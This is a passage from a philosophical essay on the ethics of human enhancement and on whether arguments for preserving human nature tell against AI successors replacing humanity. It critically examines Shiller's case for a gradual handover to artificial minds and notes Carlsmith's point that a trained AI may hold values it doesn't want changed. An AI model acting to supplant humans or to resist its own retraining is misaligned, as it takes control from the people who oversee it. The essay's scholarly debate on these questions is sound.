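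Buchanan's approach is more useful here because he is interested in institutions. He calls his position "anti-anti-enhancement": he rejects the general case against enhancement without making a general case for it. In *Better Than Human*, he complains that the debate has split between people who denounce any meddling with nature and people with a "heady optimism" that we can cure everything that ails humanity. He would rather ask how to use these technologies responsibly. He thinks liberal societies should give people considerable freedom to develop and use enhancements, while weighing the likely benefits and dangers of each.

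Buchanan's favourite comparison is with older enhancements such as literacy. Reading gives a person an advantage over those who can't read, but it is worth more when others can read too, and everyone benefits from living among people who can keep records and share discoveries. A drug that improved memory might work the same way, and governments would then have reason to subsidise it as they do schools. He worries more about valuable enhancements that spread slowly. With two co-authors, he has proposed an international institute to speed up the spread of useful inventions, if necessary by licensing them without the patent holder's agreement.

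Savulescu gives a similar answer to the fear of a society divided between enhanced and unenhanced people. Natural talents are already unfairly distributed, he says, and enhancement might let the ungifted catch up. Whether they do will depend on how institutions treat the worst off. This is true, but it answers the fear only where institutions treat the worst off well. Literacy took centuries to reach most of the world's poor, and parents who can't afford an embryo test today may take little comfort in knowing that a fairer society would pay for it. Buchanan's view has the advantage of making fair distribution part of the question from the start. It gives an individual couple less guidance than Savulescu's, but they may not need much if the available choices are fair and safe.

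### The disability objection

Many disabled people say their lives are good and that much of the difficulty in them comes from how other people have arranged the world. More than half of the people with serious disabilities whom Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed for a 1999 study rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Adrienne Asch, an American bioethicist who was blind, objected that parents who select against a disability let a single trait stand for the whole child.

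Savulescu and Kahane accept part of this. They treat a disability as a condition that tends to make a person's life go worse, but hold that whether it does depends on the person and her circumstances. Their principle doesn't favour normal children as such, so if a deaf child would flourish as much as a hearing one in a family and community that used sign language, parents would have no reason to prefer the hearing child. Savulescu also defends parents' legal right to choose a child with a disability, even where he thinks they have chosen badly.

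Asch's objection is harder to answer. Savulescu says that curing disability need not involve discriminating against disabled people. But a cure removes a condition from an existing person, whereas selection replaces one possible child with another. Still, a woman with rubella who postpones pregnancy until she has recovered also has a different child, and she isn't insulting people who were born deaf because of rubella. Parents who choose Edith over Nora needn't think that people with asthma shouldn't exist. But a government poster urging every couple to make the same kind of choice would be much harder to interpret so charitably.

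Savulescu's answer about racism also creates a difficulty for him. If parents should respond to prejudice by changing society rather than by choosing paler children, a disabled critic can ask why they shouldn't respond to a shortage of ramps and interpreters the same way. Often they should, but some conditions would bring pain or an early death even in a perfectly fair society, so the case for selecting against those is stronger.

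### Who knows which life is best?

Even parents who accept procreative beneficence may disagree about what makes a life good. Savulescu mentions three kinds of theory, on which a good life consists in pleasant experiences, in getting what one wants, or in things such as knowledge and close relationships. He thinks parents needn't choose between them, because they all count illness as bad and value traits such as memory, patience and self-control. For self-control he cites Walter Mischel's experiment, in which four-year-olds who resisted one marshmallow to get two later had more friends and better school results a decade on. But when Tyler Watts and colleagues repeated the work with a larger and more varied group in 2018, the link with school results was much smaller, and it shrank further when they allowed for family background.

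The theories also disagree about important cases. Sparrow points out that if happiness is a feeling, the best embryo may be the one whose brain chemistry would keep it cheerful whatever happened. If happiness means getting what one wants, parents might do well to choose a child with few ambitions. Savulescu could avoid both conclusions by saying that some things are worth having whether or not people want them. But he would then have to defend a list of those things, and Sandel might reply that openness to the unbidden belongs on it.

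Savulescu would let parents experiment. He follows John Stuart Mill, who thought that people discover which lives are good by trying different ones, and suggests that "experiments in reproduction" would be just as instructive. But parents would be experimenting on a child, whereas Mill's experimenters tried out ways of life on themselves. Savulescu therefore asks for more evidence that a trait is good for the child and requires that she have other lives open to her.

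Savulescu also denies that everyone would choose the same kind of child, since people value different things. He notes that about one couple in ten continue a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome. This is a fair prediction of what parents will do, but Sparrow was asking what they ought to do. If there is a best child, the couples who choose differently are making a mistake. Savulescu could say instead that several very different lives may be equally good, or that nobody can rank them. This is probably true of a contented vet and a contented violinist. His principle would then tell parents to avoid the worse prospects and leave them to choose among the rest. The amateur musicians would be free to make their edit, but could hardly claim a duty to make it.

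## Do the arguments for preserving human nature count against AI successors?

Habermas, Fukuyama and Sandel worried about people having children with altered genes. AI could succeed humans without altering anyone, and human nature could stay as it is until the last human died. An argument against changing people may therefore be irrelevant to replacing them, or it may apply with more force, depending on which premise it relies on.

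### What Habermas, Fukuyama and Sandel have said about AI

A profile of Fukuyama in Prospect (2026), published to mark his memoir, *In the Realm of the Last Man*, which came out that September, describes his fear that a cascade of technical failures will overwhelm people who can't read a paper map when their GPS stops working. Earlier in the year, in Aarhus University's *Fukuyama* (2026), he said the greatest fear about AI was inequality between people and between countries, and that nobody yet knows whether AI will replace workers or help them. Before that, in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, the podcaster Joseph Walker had asked him whether a machine could have Factor X, the bundle of human qualities on which he bases equal rights.

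*Jürgen Habermas (1929-2026)* (Nicholls, 2026) calls Habermas, who died in 2026, a philosopher of the twentieth century. He mentioned AI once in his conversation with Steinmetz-Jenkins (2025), *Jürgen Habermas Still Believes in Modernity*. He said philosophy should help to explain what changes such as AI's role in the workplace and discoveries in reproductive medicine mean for human beings. A few months earlier, he had objected to the "Habermas Machine", a Google DeepMind tool that mediates group discussions. According to *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), a blog's report of an article in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, he said the project seemed to be using his name for promotion and its researchers had misunderstood his theory.

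Habermas had touched on succession much earlier, in *The Future of Human Nature*, which mentions computer engineers who imagined autonomous robots that would make flesh-and-blood people an outdated model. He considered these images fanciful but thought they could still blur distinctions that people rely on every day.

Sandel told the Harvard Gazette in 2020 that AI raised problems of privacy and bias. He thought the deepest question was whether some decisions need human judgment.

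None of these remarks is an argument about succession. Applying the three men's premises to it means drawing conclusions that they didn't draw themselves.

### Minds that other people designed throughout

Habermas objects that parents who edit an embryo decide part of what their daughter starts with. The makers of an artificial mind decide far more, because they choose its structure, the material it learns from and the behaviour they reward. Suppose a company builds a mind to run hospitals, and it turns out to be a person, with experiences and reasons of its own, who would rather study birds. If the musicians threaten their daughter's authorship of her life by choosing part of her beginning, the company ought to threaten this mind's authorship more, since it chose the whole of the mind's beginning.

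But if her parents had left the embryo alone, the daughter would have grown up with the ear that chance gave her, whereas the hospital mind would not exist if the company hadn't made it. Nobody took an unchosen endowment away from it, because it never had one. In that respect it is more like a child from a selected embryo than an edited child, and it can't complain that its makers should have let it begin naturally.

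Habermas could reply that the machine still has nothing of its own from which to judge its makers. But if it could reason, it could judge them with reasons, just as the daughter can judge her parents. If its makers had built it so that it couldn't question its purpose, that would be a serious objection to them. But the same objection applies to a genetic edit for docility, and it doesn't depend on chance at conception.

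Two facts about machines weaken the argument further. Habermas granted that his objection would lapse if the edited person could painlessly undo the edit, and software is easier to revise than a body. If its makers let it edit its own workings, a machine might quickly change its love of hospitals. Developers also control less than the word "design" suggests, because large networks trained on enormous amounts of text often develop abilities and habits that their developers didn't plan. It is doubtful whether an accident in training could give a machine what Habermas thought chance gave a child. But if it couldn't, he would need to explain what is special about accidents at conception.

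The remaining humans don't share the machine's complaint, whether or not it is sound, because nobody designed them. Each could be the author of her life until she died, even in the last generation. The authorship argument therefore supports at most an objection on behalf of the replacements and none on behalf of the people who would disappear, which is an odd result for a defence of human nature.

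Habermas's argument about equality, which rules out dependence that can never be reversed, is a stronger objection to AI successors. People governed by far more capable machines might be healthy, well treated and even able to petition for changes, but they could never take over the government. This objection needs no claim about genes, but it applies only while there are humans to be dependent.

His fear about species ethics also carries over in part. If a company sold, copied and deleted minds that everyone believed to be persons, people would get daily practice in treating persons as products, and might come to treat one another that way. This could happen long before succession. But as with embryos, this is a prediction about culture. It also assumes that people would regard the machines as persons, since people who saw them as appliances would learn nothing bad from switching them off.

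### Does Factor X need genes?

Machines have no genes, so by Fukuyama's genetic definition they could never have a human nature. But this conclusion follows only from how he defines the term. If we defined music as sound that people make on purpose, birdsong would not be music, but we would not have learned whether it was worth listening to.

When Walker put the question to him, Fukuyama said most people would think AI lacks consciousness and the range of emotions that humans feel. He didn't mention genes. He called the Turing test a ridiculous way to decide whether a machine is in effect human, because it measures only outward behaviour, and chatbots can already say "please" without seeming to feel anything. In an example he borrowed from the writer Robert Wright, a person who touches a flame feels pain and pulls her hand away, but an engineer could program a robot with a heat sensor to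 do the same without any pain. Fukuyama thinks this kind of inner feeling is crucial, and says he has no idea how anyone would know whether a machine had it. He also considers it a huge unproven assumption that a big enough computer would become conscious.

In his other answers to Walker, he also judges creatures by what they can feel and do. He thinks his dog has the emotional life of a child of three or four, so it would be wrong to treat her merely as something useful, though she shouldn't vote. Neanderthals pose "a real problem" for him. He would protect them from pain and from having their babies taken away, but he isn't sure they could make political choices. He agreed with Walker that they might have something less than the full Factor X, and accepted that this could mean more than one set of natural rights. This way of judging is much closer to personism than to the genetic definition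 in his book. It also seems to imply, though he didn't say so, that a machine that really did reason, love and suffer would have a claim to rights.

The fear of two classes of rights-holders applies more directly to AI successors. Fukuyama told Walker that liberalism and democracy assume that humans are equal, and that people would give up this premise if they accepted that there were different categories of human beings. Machines could become a class below humans, doing work that nobody would let a person do without pay, or a class above them. Walker mentioned Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that one of the company's models was conscious, and suggested that persuasive machines might win political rights whether or not they felt anything. Fukuyama replied only that this might happen. If it did, human voters could be outnumbered by machines that had nothing at stake,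 since a company can copy a program much faster than people can raise a child.

Fukuyama thinks the main question about AI is whether people will give machines the power to make life-and-death decisions, and he suspects they will. This is a reason to fear the transition to a machine civilisation, but it is not an objection to the result, because a world of only machines would have no humans whom the machines could rank below themselves. It also does not count against a gradual succession in which humans kept all their rights until the last of them died.

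Another of his worries may matter more. He told Walker that anyone who could engineer people would probably try to make them more compliant, and that labour camps and propaganda had failed to do this because human nature resisted. Machines have no inherited nature to resist with, and developers already train AI systems to follow instructions. A civilisation of obedient minds might keep whatever rules its founders gave it, including the bad ones. This is a good reason to want successors who can refuse orders, but it is a reason to want human successors only if no other kind could refuse.

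### Mastery over the future

Couples who choose an embryo can't know what their child will be like, but a company that builds a mind can write a specification and discard every version that doesn't meet it. If wanting mastery over one's children is a fault, as Sandel thinks, building minds to order is an extreme example of it. His concern about the habit of mastery also applies, since engineers who spent their days adjusting personalities might become impatient with colleagues and children whose personalities they couldn't adjust.

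Yet trying to guarantee that the future will always belong to beings like us also looks like a desire for mastery. A father who can't bear the thought of his son leaving the family firm shows little openness to the unbidden. Someone could therefore use Sandel's premise to argue for letting strange successors develop in their own way.

Sandel's defenders can fairly reply that parents should be open to whatever child they have, but nobody has to have a child to practise openness. Refusing to create a mind is also different from trying to control one that already exists. This reply rebuts the argument for succession but doesn't provide one against it, because people who don't create a mind show neither mastery nor openness.

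The idea of life as a gift may be more useful. Hauskeller's point that a gift obliges the recipient to look after it is easier to apply to the human world than to genes, because the human world does have givers of a sort, the earlier generations who raised children and left them languages, farmland and songs. Ending humanity because something more impressive had come along would treat their work as disposable. This extension of Hauskeller's point gives people a reason to take care of what they inherited. It doesn't clearly forbid passing it on to machines, since an heir may leave a house to someone outside the family. Much would depend on whether the machines could enjoy what they inherited.

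### Lewis's conditioners

Sandel's worry is about what a desire for mastery does to the people who have it. C. S. Lewis, the British writer best known for the Narnia stories, was more concerned about those on the receiving end. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943) he imagined scientists gaining complete control over human nature through eugenics and education. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whenever human beings gain power over nature, some of them gain power over others.
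2. Earlier generations have such power over later ones, because they shape the world and the values that later ones inherit.
3. A generation that could make its descendants whatever it pleased would rule all later generations, who would be weaker than anyone before them, however good their machines.
4. Within that generation, only a few people would decide. Lewis calls them the conditioners.
5. Earlier teachers passed on a morality that they thought bound them too. The conditioners would choose which morality to produce, so they would have nothing to guide the choice except their own impulses.

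Lewis calls the shared morality the Tao, and thinks it is objective and much the same in every culture. His example is a Roman father who teaches his son that it is noble to die for one's country. If the father believes this, he is passing on what he has received, but if he doesn't believe it and only finds brave sons useful, he is conditioning the boy. Lewis compares the first to "old birds teaching young birds to fly" and the second to a poultry-keeper, who shapes his birds for purposes they know nothing about.

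The American philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the argument to AI in his 2024 essay "On the Abolition of Man". He takes seriously the possibility that AI could greatly speed up science and enable people now alive to set the values that guide the future. Even if everyone alive took part in the decision, they would be few compared with those who had to live with it. But he denies that shaping the values of later minds has to be tyranny.

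Carlsmith first objects that Lewis's argument would also condemn ordinary parenting. If there is no objective morality, then by Lewis's reasoning a mother who teaches her toddler to share is a small-scale tyrant. She can't avoid this by consulting the child's values, because a toddler doesn't have settled ones. Carlsmith also points out that although it might be frightening if only an objective morality could save parents from tyranny, that isn't evidence that one exists.

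Carlsmith's main objection is that Lewis confuses choosing who will exist with changing someone who already does. In Carlsmith's imaginary case, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only to make paperclips. You push the boulder towards another button, which instead creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty and is very glad to exist. You have decided what the new person will care about, which is different from breaking into Alice's house at night and rewiring her brain.

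Being able to predict what Bob would do doesn't make him less free either. Carlsmith asks his readers to imagine learning that a powerful being had created them because they would pursue their present goals. They could still leave their jobs or join the circus. Carlsmith's position is a version of compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even though their choices have causes. On this view, Bob acts freely when he acts on his own motives and nobody coerces him, whoever gave him those motives. If Carlsmith is right, Habermas's argument about authorship faces a problem too, since the daughter's freedom would depend on how she makes decisions now and not on whether someone once had a plan for her.

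Carlsmith doesn't think this clears current AI developers. They repeatedly adjust an existing network rather than creating a finished Bob all at once, and at some point the network may have acquired values it doesn't want changed. Further training would then be closer to rewiring Alice. He thinks anyone trying to give AI systems acceptable values has to ask whether the methods resemble brainwashing.

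Carlsmith would permit some forced changes. Suppose a Nazi is about to kill five children, and the only way to stop him is a dart whose drug will permanently make him kind. Carlsmith would fire it, but not at a law-abiding neighbour who stacks boxes of paperclips in her garden, although her values may be just as alien to his. He treats them differently because the Nazi is about to violate other people's most basic rights. For AI systems that matter morally, this suggests that people may be justified in altering one that would otherwise kill them, but not in continuing until it is their ideal servant. Carlsmith also gives weight to consent and to the method. He is happy for others to try to change his values with a thought experiment, but not by adjusting his neurons.

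Creating new minds can go wrong too, even if nobody alters them afterwards. They might be unhappy with their values, or their makers might owe them resources that are hard to provide. Carlsmith's most telling example is a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. This still looks like tyranny, even though each copy is glad to exist and nobody has altered any of them.

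Carlsmith uses the dictator to show that the difference between Alice and Bob doesn't settle everything. The example also suggests that the dictator wronged everyone else, even if the copies have no obvious complaint, because he alone decided a question that belonged to all of them. So the fourth step of Lewis's argument holds despite Carlsmith's criticism, and it doesn't depend on the Tao. A company that built humanity's successors according to its own tastes would wrong other people even if the successors had wonderful lives.

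That objection is to a few people making the decision, and it would apply equally if they arranged for the future to be human for ever. It may be more urgent with machines, because human children have always drifted from their parents' plans, while software can copy itself exactly and keep the same values for a very long time.

Leaving the future to chance would avoid having conditioners. Carlsmith doesn't think this is automatically better, since undirected nature has also produced smallpox and dementia. He wants civilisation to become much wiser before anyone makes an irrevocable choice, and he wants the process to be fair and inclusive. If people went through such a process and then chose machine successors, little in Lewis's argument would count against that choice, unless he is right that only the Tao could give them the authority to make it.

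### Jonas's duty that there be a humanity

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas directly addressed the disappearance of humanity. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he proposed a new basic rule that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. The word "genuine" excludes degrading alterations, but the rule first requires that human beings go on existing.

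Jonas thought that earlier moral philosophers hadn't needed this rule because nobody had been able to end humanity. Kant's test is whether a person could will that everyone act on her principle. Jonas pointed out that someone could, without contradicting herself, will that people now alive enjoy themselves and that humanity then end. He thought that a person may sometimes risk her own life, but that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence. He also accepted that his rule implies a duty to have children, though not for each individual.

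Jonas would therefore oppose even the gentlest succession. Suppose people have fewer children each generation because they are busy and content, machines take over the work, and the last humans die of old age, well cared for. Habermas and Fukuyama would have little to object to, since nobody has designed, enslaved or lied to these people, but Jonas would say that they had failed in their first duty.

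Jonas agreed that people who never exist have no claim to exist, so he couldn't base the duty to continue humanity on a wrong done to children who were never born. He based it instead on a theory about life, arguing that every organism has purposes, because it has to keep working to stay alive, and that a world with purposes is better than one without. Human beings, in his view, are the only creatures who can take responsibility for others, so their first responsibility is to make sure that beings capable of responsibility continue to exist. His model was the responsibility for a newborn baby, whose mere breathing, he thought, obliges the adults around it to look after it.

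The early steps are weak. A tapeworm works hard to stay alive, but it doesn't follow that the world is better for having tapeworms. The baby's claim is convincing because the baby exists, and Jonas had already conceded that people who will never exist make no such claim. The last step is the most plausible. Many people would agree that something very important would be lost if nobody were left who could care for anyone else.

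But that thought doesn't depend on anything specifically human. If machines could take responsibility for other beings, responsibility would still exist after the last human died. Jonas would probably have denied that they could. In his earlier work on biology, he argued that a machine has no purposes of its own and only serves those of whoever built it. An organism has something at stake in what it does, because it dies if it stops. This distinguishes a tapeworm from a thermostat, but metabolism may not be the only thing that can give a being something at stake. A machine that actually dreaded being switched off, and didn't just produce text saying so, would have a lot at stake.

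Jonas's argument therefore also depends on whether machines feel anything, the question Fukuyama couldn't answer. If they feel nothing, Jonas's argument counts strongly against succession, because nobody would be left who could care about anything. If they can feel and be responsible for their actions, it gives a reason to ensure that responsible beings continue, but Jonas would need a further argument to show that those beings must be human.

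Jonas also held that when everything is at stake, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. This rule doesn't depend on his theory of life. A government that handed the future to machines without knowing whether they were conscious would be risking the whole of humanity on the chance that they were, and it might never find out if they weren't. The rule could be too strict for ordinary decisions, since there is always a gloomy forecast to be found, but it is much more reasonable for a decision that nobody could reverse. Better evidence about machine consciousness would weaken this reason for caution, though it may be very hard to get.

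### Which premises carry over?

| Premise | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas: a person needs an unchosen beginning to be the author of her life | Partly | Machines might complain of their design, but they lost no natural beginning, and the remaining humans keep theirs |
| Habermas: nobody should depend irreversibly on another | Fully, while humans remain | People ruled by abler machines could never change places with them |
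| Habermas: making persons to order changes how people see one another | Partly | It is an untested prediction and requires people to regard machines as persons |
| Fukuyama: equal rights rest on a genetic nature | Not at all | It excludes machines by definition, and his own remarks on AI rely on consciousness |
| Fukuyama: unequal classes endanger equal rights | Fully, while humans remain | The danger ends when only one class is left |
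| Sandel: the drive to mastery is a fault | Partly | It counts against building minds to order and also against insisting on a human future |
| Lewis: a few people would decide for everyone later | Fully | It applies to any small group that fixes the future, human or artificial |
| Jonas: there must be a humanity | Partly | The rule forbids succession, but its foundation supports responsible beings of any kind |
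| Jonas: nobody may gamble with humanity's existence | Fully | It holds for as long as nobody knows what the successors would be like |

The premises that apply fully to AI successors are about power and risk, and liberals can accept all of them. They count heavily against a succession that is abrupt or arranged by a few companies. They count much less against a slow succession that people understood and agreed to, with successors who were known to be conscious and who treated the last humans well. Jonas's first rule would still forbid even this kind of succession, but such successors could satisfy the best reason he gives for the rule.

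## Do the liberal principles recommend replacing humanity with AI?

Liberals may have few objections to conscious machines gradually replacing humanity by agreement, and some liberal principles may even recommend it. If parents should have the child with the best expected life, and machines could have better lives than people, perhaps the next generation should be machines. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues for that conclusion.

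### Shiller's argument

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way.
2. It will be comparatively easy to make these minds without human vices and weaknesses.
3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and effort that support human lives could support better artificial ones.
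5. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, so the cost to people would be low.
6. So once such minds are possible, humanity should arrange its own extinction in their favour.

The first two premises are assumptions about technology that Shiller doesn't try to prove. The successors he imagines would be conscious, fall in love and write novels full of self-doubt. He wants to leave out weaknesses such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy. He attributes these to evolution, which selected for our ancestors' survival over their happiness.

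Shiller supports the third premise by comparing it with a widely accepted principle, that nobody should improve her own life if future generations would lose far more than she gains. It would be wrong to keep heating the climate for profit, even though the people who suffered would owe their existence to that choice. But if no particular person is worse off, what makes the choice wrong must be that it favors a future with less well-being over one with more. Shiller concludes that people who pass up a better future can be criticized for the same reason. He adds that most large policies have both good and bad effects on the distant future, so anyone who gave weight only to the harms would have to oppose nearly all of them.

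The two principles are easier to separate than Shiller thinks. A landlord who lets a flat with dangerous wiring wrongs whoever moves in, but he wrongs nobody by leaving out a marble bathroom. Similarly, people may owe whoever comes after them a stable climate and a decent start without having to supply the future with the happiest possible inhabitants. Shiller says that sceptics could deny that we owe future generations much, and calls this an extreme view with few adherents. This more limited view of our duties isn't extreme. It does have trouble with Parfit's example of the medical programmes, which suggests that there is some reason to prefer better-off people even when nobody would be badly off. But Shiller needs a much stronger reason than that, whereas we can judge ordinary policies as long as benefits count for something.

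Shiller draws his conclusion from his own principle, which parallels procreative beneficence, Savulescu's principle for choosing between possible children. He thinks it makes no moral difference that artificial offspring would be made of silicon and wouldn't "emerge directly from our genitals". In a note, he says that Savulescu's principle would support most of his argument by itself, but he adds his own because a lasting utopia would benefit every later generation, not just the next one. In another note, he says it is about as plausible that people should also end all animal life on Earth and replace the desperate lives of wild animals with better ones.

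His practical proposal is milder than this suggests. Each generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have the machines for company as well as each other. He doesn't want anyone to commit suicide, impose replacement on people who oppose it, or stop others from having children. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty, but calls it "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

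But his third premise doesn't supply these limits. It protects people only from burdens that are large compared with the benefit, and almost any burden is small compared with a utopia that lasts indefinitely. A harsh law against having children might bring the utopia forward by centuries. To rule out such a law, Shiller needs rights that a better future can't outweigh. He mentions a right to reproductive autonomy, but says only that it may leave the final choice to parents.

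### Three objections and his replies

Some people think that imperfection improves a life, because an achievement means little to someone who couldn't have failed. Shiller agrees that obstacles matter, but he thinks it very unlikely that human beings happen to have just the right amount of misery. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test relies on similar reasoning. Parents don't teach their children to mismanage money to make them value solvency more later. If some imperfections make lives better, the designers of artificial minds could include them.

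Another objection is that people could improve human beings instead of replacing them. Shiller replies that building new minds will probably be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair. He also thinks that some human faults may be impossible to remove safely, because genes and environment interact in such complicated ways. Even perfect humans would need food and a lot of room. The strength of this last point depends on how much the machines would consume, which nobody can know before building one.

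The remaining objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller expects that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than people do, and he notes that humanity has been very bad for other species. He also doubts that it is fair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety, yet he suggests that a token number of humans could live in small communities for that purpose. In *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, the Italian philosopher Maurizio Balistreri (2024) considers a similar idea, that humans could remind machines what it is like to be vulnerable. He thinks it would be wrong to bring people into the world merely as a means to this, especially if they couldn't expect good lives.

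### Must Savulescu, Harris and Buchanan agree?

Of the liberal principles, Savulescu's procreative beneficence is the most likely to recommend replacing humanity with AI. Balistreri notes that Savulescu applies it only to human parents having human children, but sees nothing in the principle to justify that restriction. The principle compares lives by how well they go, so it seems to favour an artificial child who would be cleverer, healthier and less likely to die. John Danaher had drawn the same conclusion in 2018.

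One reply is that the principle concerns the children a couple could have, and a machine might not be one of them. A mind that was cleverer than its makers from the start and never needed them would hardly be their child. The lack of a genetic tie can't be the reason, because adoptive parents are parents too. Balistreri thinks a couple might come to love a robot that grew up slowly in their care. Shiller's successors could be raised this way, although populating a planet would be slow if each one took eighteen years to bring up.

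Savulescu can also appeal to the qualification "other things being equal", since couples have an interest in raising a child they can understand. Balistreri makes a related objection to the principle itself, arguing that parents' happiness matters too and that parents who feel they have sacrificed everything may care for their children less well. But the qualification doesn't guarantee that humanity will continue. If a machine's life would be many times better than a human child's, the couple's wish for a human baby would have to count for a lot to outweigh that difference.

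Balistreri would replace procreative beneficence with a principle of parental responsibility, which he takes from Bonnie Steinbock and Ron McClamrock. It requires parents to give their child a good life, but not the best one available. A couple could then responsibly have a human baby even if a machine would have been happier. But Balistreri fears that if machines took the most important jobs and most of the power, human children might no longer be able to expect a satisfying life, and responsible parents would have reason to prefer a machine.

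Savulescu could reply, as he did to Sparrow's point about racist societies, that people should change the society. If machines were pushing human children aside, restraining the machines would make more sense than no longer having children.

Savulescu has also treated human extinction as something to prevent. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, report that he and Ingmar Persson think our moral psychology changes too slowly for the technology we now have. Savulescu and Persson recommend biological moral enhancement to make humanity less likely to destroy itself. That doesn't commit Savulescu to rejecting artificial successors, since someone can want to prevent nuclear war and still welcome a peaceful handover to AI.

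Harris agrees with Shiller that it doesn't matter what a person is made of. In *The "Life" of the Mind* (2024), he defines persons as creatures who know that they have minds. He argues that they deserve equal concern, respect and protection, whatever their species and whether or not they are biologically alive. He thinks many future people may be "functionally immortal", and some of them may be AI. He had already discussed superintelligent AI alongside enhanced beings in *Reading The Minds of Those Who Never Lived* (2019).

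Equal concern for machine persons gives nobody a reason to replace human ones. Harris's duty to enhance doesn't either, because replacing people doesn't improve them. His claim that death is the ultimate injustice is more of a problem for him, because every human baby will one day die, whereas a machine might not. If a couple could create either, this looks like a strong reason to create the machine. Harris could answer that the remedy for death is to help people live longer, and that most people are glad to have been born even though they will die.

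Buchanan can resist Shiller most easily, because he recognises no general duty to enhance and therefore no duty to produce the happiest possible population. On his threshold view, machine persons wouldn't have higher moral status than human ones, however clever they were. But he thinks destroying human nature isn't wrong in itself. If people decided to die out and leave the world to machines, he could ask how they had reached the decision and who would lose by it, but he couldn't object that the species ought to continue.

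Liberals also defend reproductive liberty, but that liberty only prevents governments from imposing replacement and doesn't show that replacement would be bad. Shiller accepts reproductive liberty, though it may limit his proposal more than he suggests. Suppose 99 people in 100 took his advice and the rest went on having large families. The population would fall sharply and then recover, and nobody could complete the extinction without interfering with those families. Governments might prefer persuasion. Balistreri imagines them offering tax breaks to people who raise artificial children, the kind of mild pressure on parents that worried Sparrow.

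### Do possible beings have a claim to exist?

If nobody ever builds Shiller's machines, no machine will be deprived of happiness, so many people doubt that merely possible beings have any claim on us. Procreative beneficence doesn't require such a claim, because it only concerns which child people should have when they are already going to have one. Shiller can make his principle conditional in the same way, by saying that if there is going to be another generation, it should be whichever would be happier.

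The future humans whom machines would replace are also merely possible, so they have no claim to exist either. The doubt therefore doesn't favour them over future machines. It leaves the decision to people who already exist, many of whom want human descendants. Someone who thinks only existing people's claims matter could treat that preference as reason enough not to replace humanity. Shiller would answer that satisfying it would deprive later generations of too much, but on this view, people who never exist aren't deprived of anything.

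Gould (2021), in *Future minds and a new challenge to anti-natalism*, asks whether artificial successors challenge the view that people should stop having children. In the best-known argument for this view, David Benatar holds that the absence of suffering is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. On this reasoning, birth always harms a human being, because every human life contains some suffering. Gould suggests that minds unlike ours challenge this argument, and that humanity might have to survive until they emerge. A reply published in 2023 denied that they challenge it. Benatar's asymmetry seems to imply that people are permitted, but not required, to create a machine that could feel pleasure but never suffer, because existence wouldn't harm it and non-existence wouldn't deprive it of anything.

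### Would the successors feel anything?

Shiller thinks it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether we had made a conscious mind, but he also argues briefly that we might. Artificial versions of neurons are getting better at what real ones do, so people may eventually be able to build machines that act just as we do and for similar reasons. We would then have the same kind of evidence about their experiences as we have about animals' experiences.

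This evidence would be much weaker if the machines, unlike a dog that yelps in pain, had learnt to behave as they do by studying us. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner's test of machine consciousness, which includes asking a machine whether it conceives of itself as separate from its physical self, and how it handles ideas such as reincarnation or swapping bodies. Lavazza and Vilaça think advanced language models could easily pass unless their developers limited what they learnt. Human writing is full of good answers to such questions, so a pass would be evidence of consciousness only if the machine had worked out its answers without learning them from us.

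Shiller also says that doubt about consciousness leaves the moral question untouched. He is right that someone whose only objection is that machines can't feel would have none left if it turned out that they could. But people would have to decide before they were certain, and the decision would be irreversible. Let the value of a human future be 1, the value of a future with conscious successors be k, and the value of a future with unconscious ones be 0. If p is the probability that the successors would be conscious, replacement has the higher expected value whenever

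p × k > 1

If machines' lives would make the future twice as good, p has to be above one half. If they would make it a hundred times as good, because they were very happy and used few resources, a probability of 2 per cent would be enough. Someone who maximised expected value would then accept a 98 per cent chance of a world in which nobody felt anything.

Few people would take that gamble, and Shiller's own reasoning gives them a good reason to wait. The proposal is attractive because a machine civilisation would last so long, but the longer it would last, the less a delay matters. If it would last a million years, waiting a thousand would lose about a thousandth of the benefit, and people might learn a great deal about consciousness in that time.

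### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça make a more modest proposal. They want humanity to survive, but think it should prepare artificial successors in case it can't, for instance because of irreversible climate change or an incurable virus. They rely partly on an argument by Guy Kahane, who wrote with Savulescu on procreative beneficence. Kahane argues that if nothing outside the Earth has value in itself, life on Earth is important on a cosmic scale. Lavazza and Vilaça infer that people should try to save at least part of that value.

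Lavazza and Vilaça's model is a robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* that studies a sick girl so that it can take her place if she dies. Robots like this could learn particular people's memories, habits and affections. Lavazza and Vilaça think they would probably not be conscious but could still behave well and add to knowledge. The robots might even restart conscious life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms towards something like human beings.

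Nobody could copy everyone, so someone would have to decide whom to copy and which traits to include. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that voters could agree and would leave the choice to a machine-learning algorithm, perhaps after a democratic decision to do so. But the algorithm could look for traits that help a society flourish only after someone had told it what counts as flourishing, and people would disagree about that too. A selfless Klara and a stubborn reformer, for example, would be good for different societies.

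The bioethicist Walter Glannon asked whether creating such successors could produce any value, and whether machines that couldn't go wrong would be superior to people with the freedom to fail. Lavazza and Vilaça, in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), reply that even unconscious successors would be "active witnesses" to what people had done and might find a way to bring consciousness back. They argue that the machines could still go wrong, because the machines would have some freedom and would operate in a changed environment. They agree with Glannon that an algorithm built on human concepts can't guarantee successors better than us, but hope it would speed up moral progress.

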